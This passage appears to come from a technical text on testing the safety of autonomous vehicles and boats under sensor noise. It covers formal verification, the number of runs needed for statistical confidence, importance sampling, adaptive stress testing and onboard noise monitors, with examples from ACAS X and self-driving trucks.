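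Formal tools can also check some neural networks directly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of these tools on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. A tool can check, for example, that a network version of the ACAS X rules always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. The network takes only a few numbers as inputs, such as relative altitude and vertical speed, so checking it is a far smaller task than checking a network that reads LiDAR. Such a proof covers only how the network responds to its inputs, not whether the sensors supply the right ones.

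### How many runs a safety claim needs

Testing works for any policy, including a neural one. If each run independently ends in a collision with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without one is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% at $p = 0.01$:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The boat therefore needs 299 runs without a collision. A plan that allows one collision needs 473 runs. Even a boat with a true collision rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 runs without a collision. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary IQN with the greedy strategy collided in 37% of runs at the lowest noise level, so it would usually fail the test within two runs.

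Each condition needs its own test, because a mixed test gives little information about rare conditions. If 10% of the 299 runs take place in fog, about 30 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate in fog is below about 10%.

With 299 runs in each of four conditions, each claim has 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be close to 20%. For all four claims to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only a quarter of the 5% error, so $0.99^n \le 0.0125$, which requires about 436 runs per condition and 1,744 in total. An operator who needs only a yes-or-no decision can use 299 runs per condition, because a boat with a collision rate of 1% or more in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all four.

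The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the target collision rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a collision. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Katz and colleagues say that billions of simulated encounters are needed.

Real-world trials can't reach such numbers, but they can check the simulator. The team behind ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. They used the data to correct their simulation tools and find performance problems, not to measure a collision rate. A boat's operator could similarly use a few dozen foggy trips to compare real LiDAR errors with simulated ones.

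### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of a noise pattern $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, the estimated collision rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{collision in run } i\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

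Suppose one noise pattern causes every collision and occurs in one trip out of 10,000. If the simulator produces it in one run out of ten, each collision counts as 0.001 of a collision. A thousand runs then estimate the rate to within about 10%, while ordinary simulation would need about 1.1 million runs for the same precision. The method depends on a good choice of $q$. If $q$ hardly ever produces a second dangerous pattern, the estimate will probably miss it and still look precise. The method also depends on knowing $p$, and the true frequency of a LiDAR fault in fog may be very uncertain.

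Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to occur. An adversarial agent learns by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances at each step, and its total reward for a simulated trip is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) - \mathbb{1}\{\text{no collision}\}\,\big(\alpha + c\, d_{\min}\big),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance to another vehicle, and $\alpha$ and $c$ set the size of the penalty. The first term favours likely disturbances, and the second draws the search towards near misses and then collisions.

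In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used this form on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and noise shifted that vehicle's perceived position. The noise grew with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the gap between the vehicles.

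The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise, so by the calculation above, its collision rate under that noise is probably below 0.15%. The trained adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns it has produced, caused collisions in nine of 300 runs (3%). Its patterns were more varied than the adversary's and much more likely under the noise model. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, and the other five were failures of the planner.

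Both methods select harmful noise, so neither percentage is a collision rate for ordinary driving. The failures are still useful to engineers. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres nearer or farther, the same adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs, so the weakness was not limited to one layout.

A search for failures can miss them, so finding none does not prove that a system is safe. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched 100 two-aircraft encounters for failures of a prototype of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. It found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of them. Some happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In the other 82, either no such failure was possible or the search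 missed it. The sensors had no noise, and the search varied only the pilots' manoeuvres.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress-test a ship's collision-avoidance system with an adversary that steers several other vessels towards the ship. The adversary's policy has a memory because the simulator exposes only part of each subsystem's state. To test how a boat like DRIQN's handles bad sensing, the adversary would have to choose LiDAR errors as well as the other vessels' movements.

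### Detecting unfamiliar noise during a trip

Tests and searches before deployment cover only the noise someone has thought to simulate. An onboard monitor can look for signs that the sensor noise has left the tested range and trigger a fallback, such as slowing down or calling a remote operator.

In the fog example, the boat that goes ahead after every "clear" reading can tolerate an error rate of up to one in six. It cannot observe its errors directly, but it can count how often two readings of the same obstacle disagree. They disagree 28% of the time at that limit and 42% of the time in fog. If the monitor raises an alarm when disagreements are significantly more common than 28%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at the limit, it needs about 66 pairs of readings for an 80% chance of detecting the fog.

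This monitor would not detect consistent errors. A sensor that misses every obstacle reports "clear" both times, so its readings never disagree and it appears to work perfectly. An alarm for too little disagreement would help, since 16 matching pairs in a row occur only about 4% of the time in clear weather, but a sensor that fails only on dark objects could still pass both checks.

*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) tests a gate that stops a robot when its scans do not provide enough evidence of a safe path. With strong independent noise of known size, the robot had no collisions in 54 scenarios but left 14 missions unfinished. Fifty-four runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 5.4%. In another 54 scenarios, where the errors included a persistent bias, the robot completed no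 missions because the gate stopped it in 52 and planning failed in the other two. A robot that took a fixed number of scans completed 30 of these missions and collided in seven. Stopping was safer, but the gate's formal limit on collisions assumes independent errors, so it did not apply here.

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent a collision. *Dual Stress* (2026) studies an alarm for vehicles that plan by model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the route ahead. In 85 simulated collisions, only this alarm gave a warning. When the simulations were rerun, braking fully from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of them. With Gaussian noise in the measured positions, braking could have prevented 289 collisions, of which 74 were caught by this alarm alone. These figures do not measure whether the alarm can recognise an unfamiliar kind of noise.

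Full braking is also a poor fallback for a boat, which keeps drifting with the current after its engines stop. Holding position or retreating also requires sensing, so the operator has to test either fallback under the same sensor faults that would trigger it.
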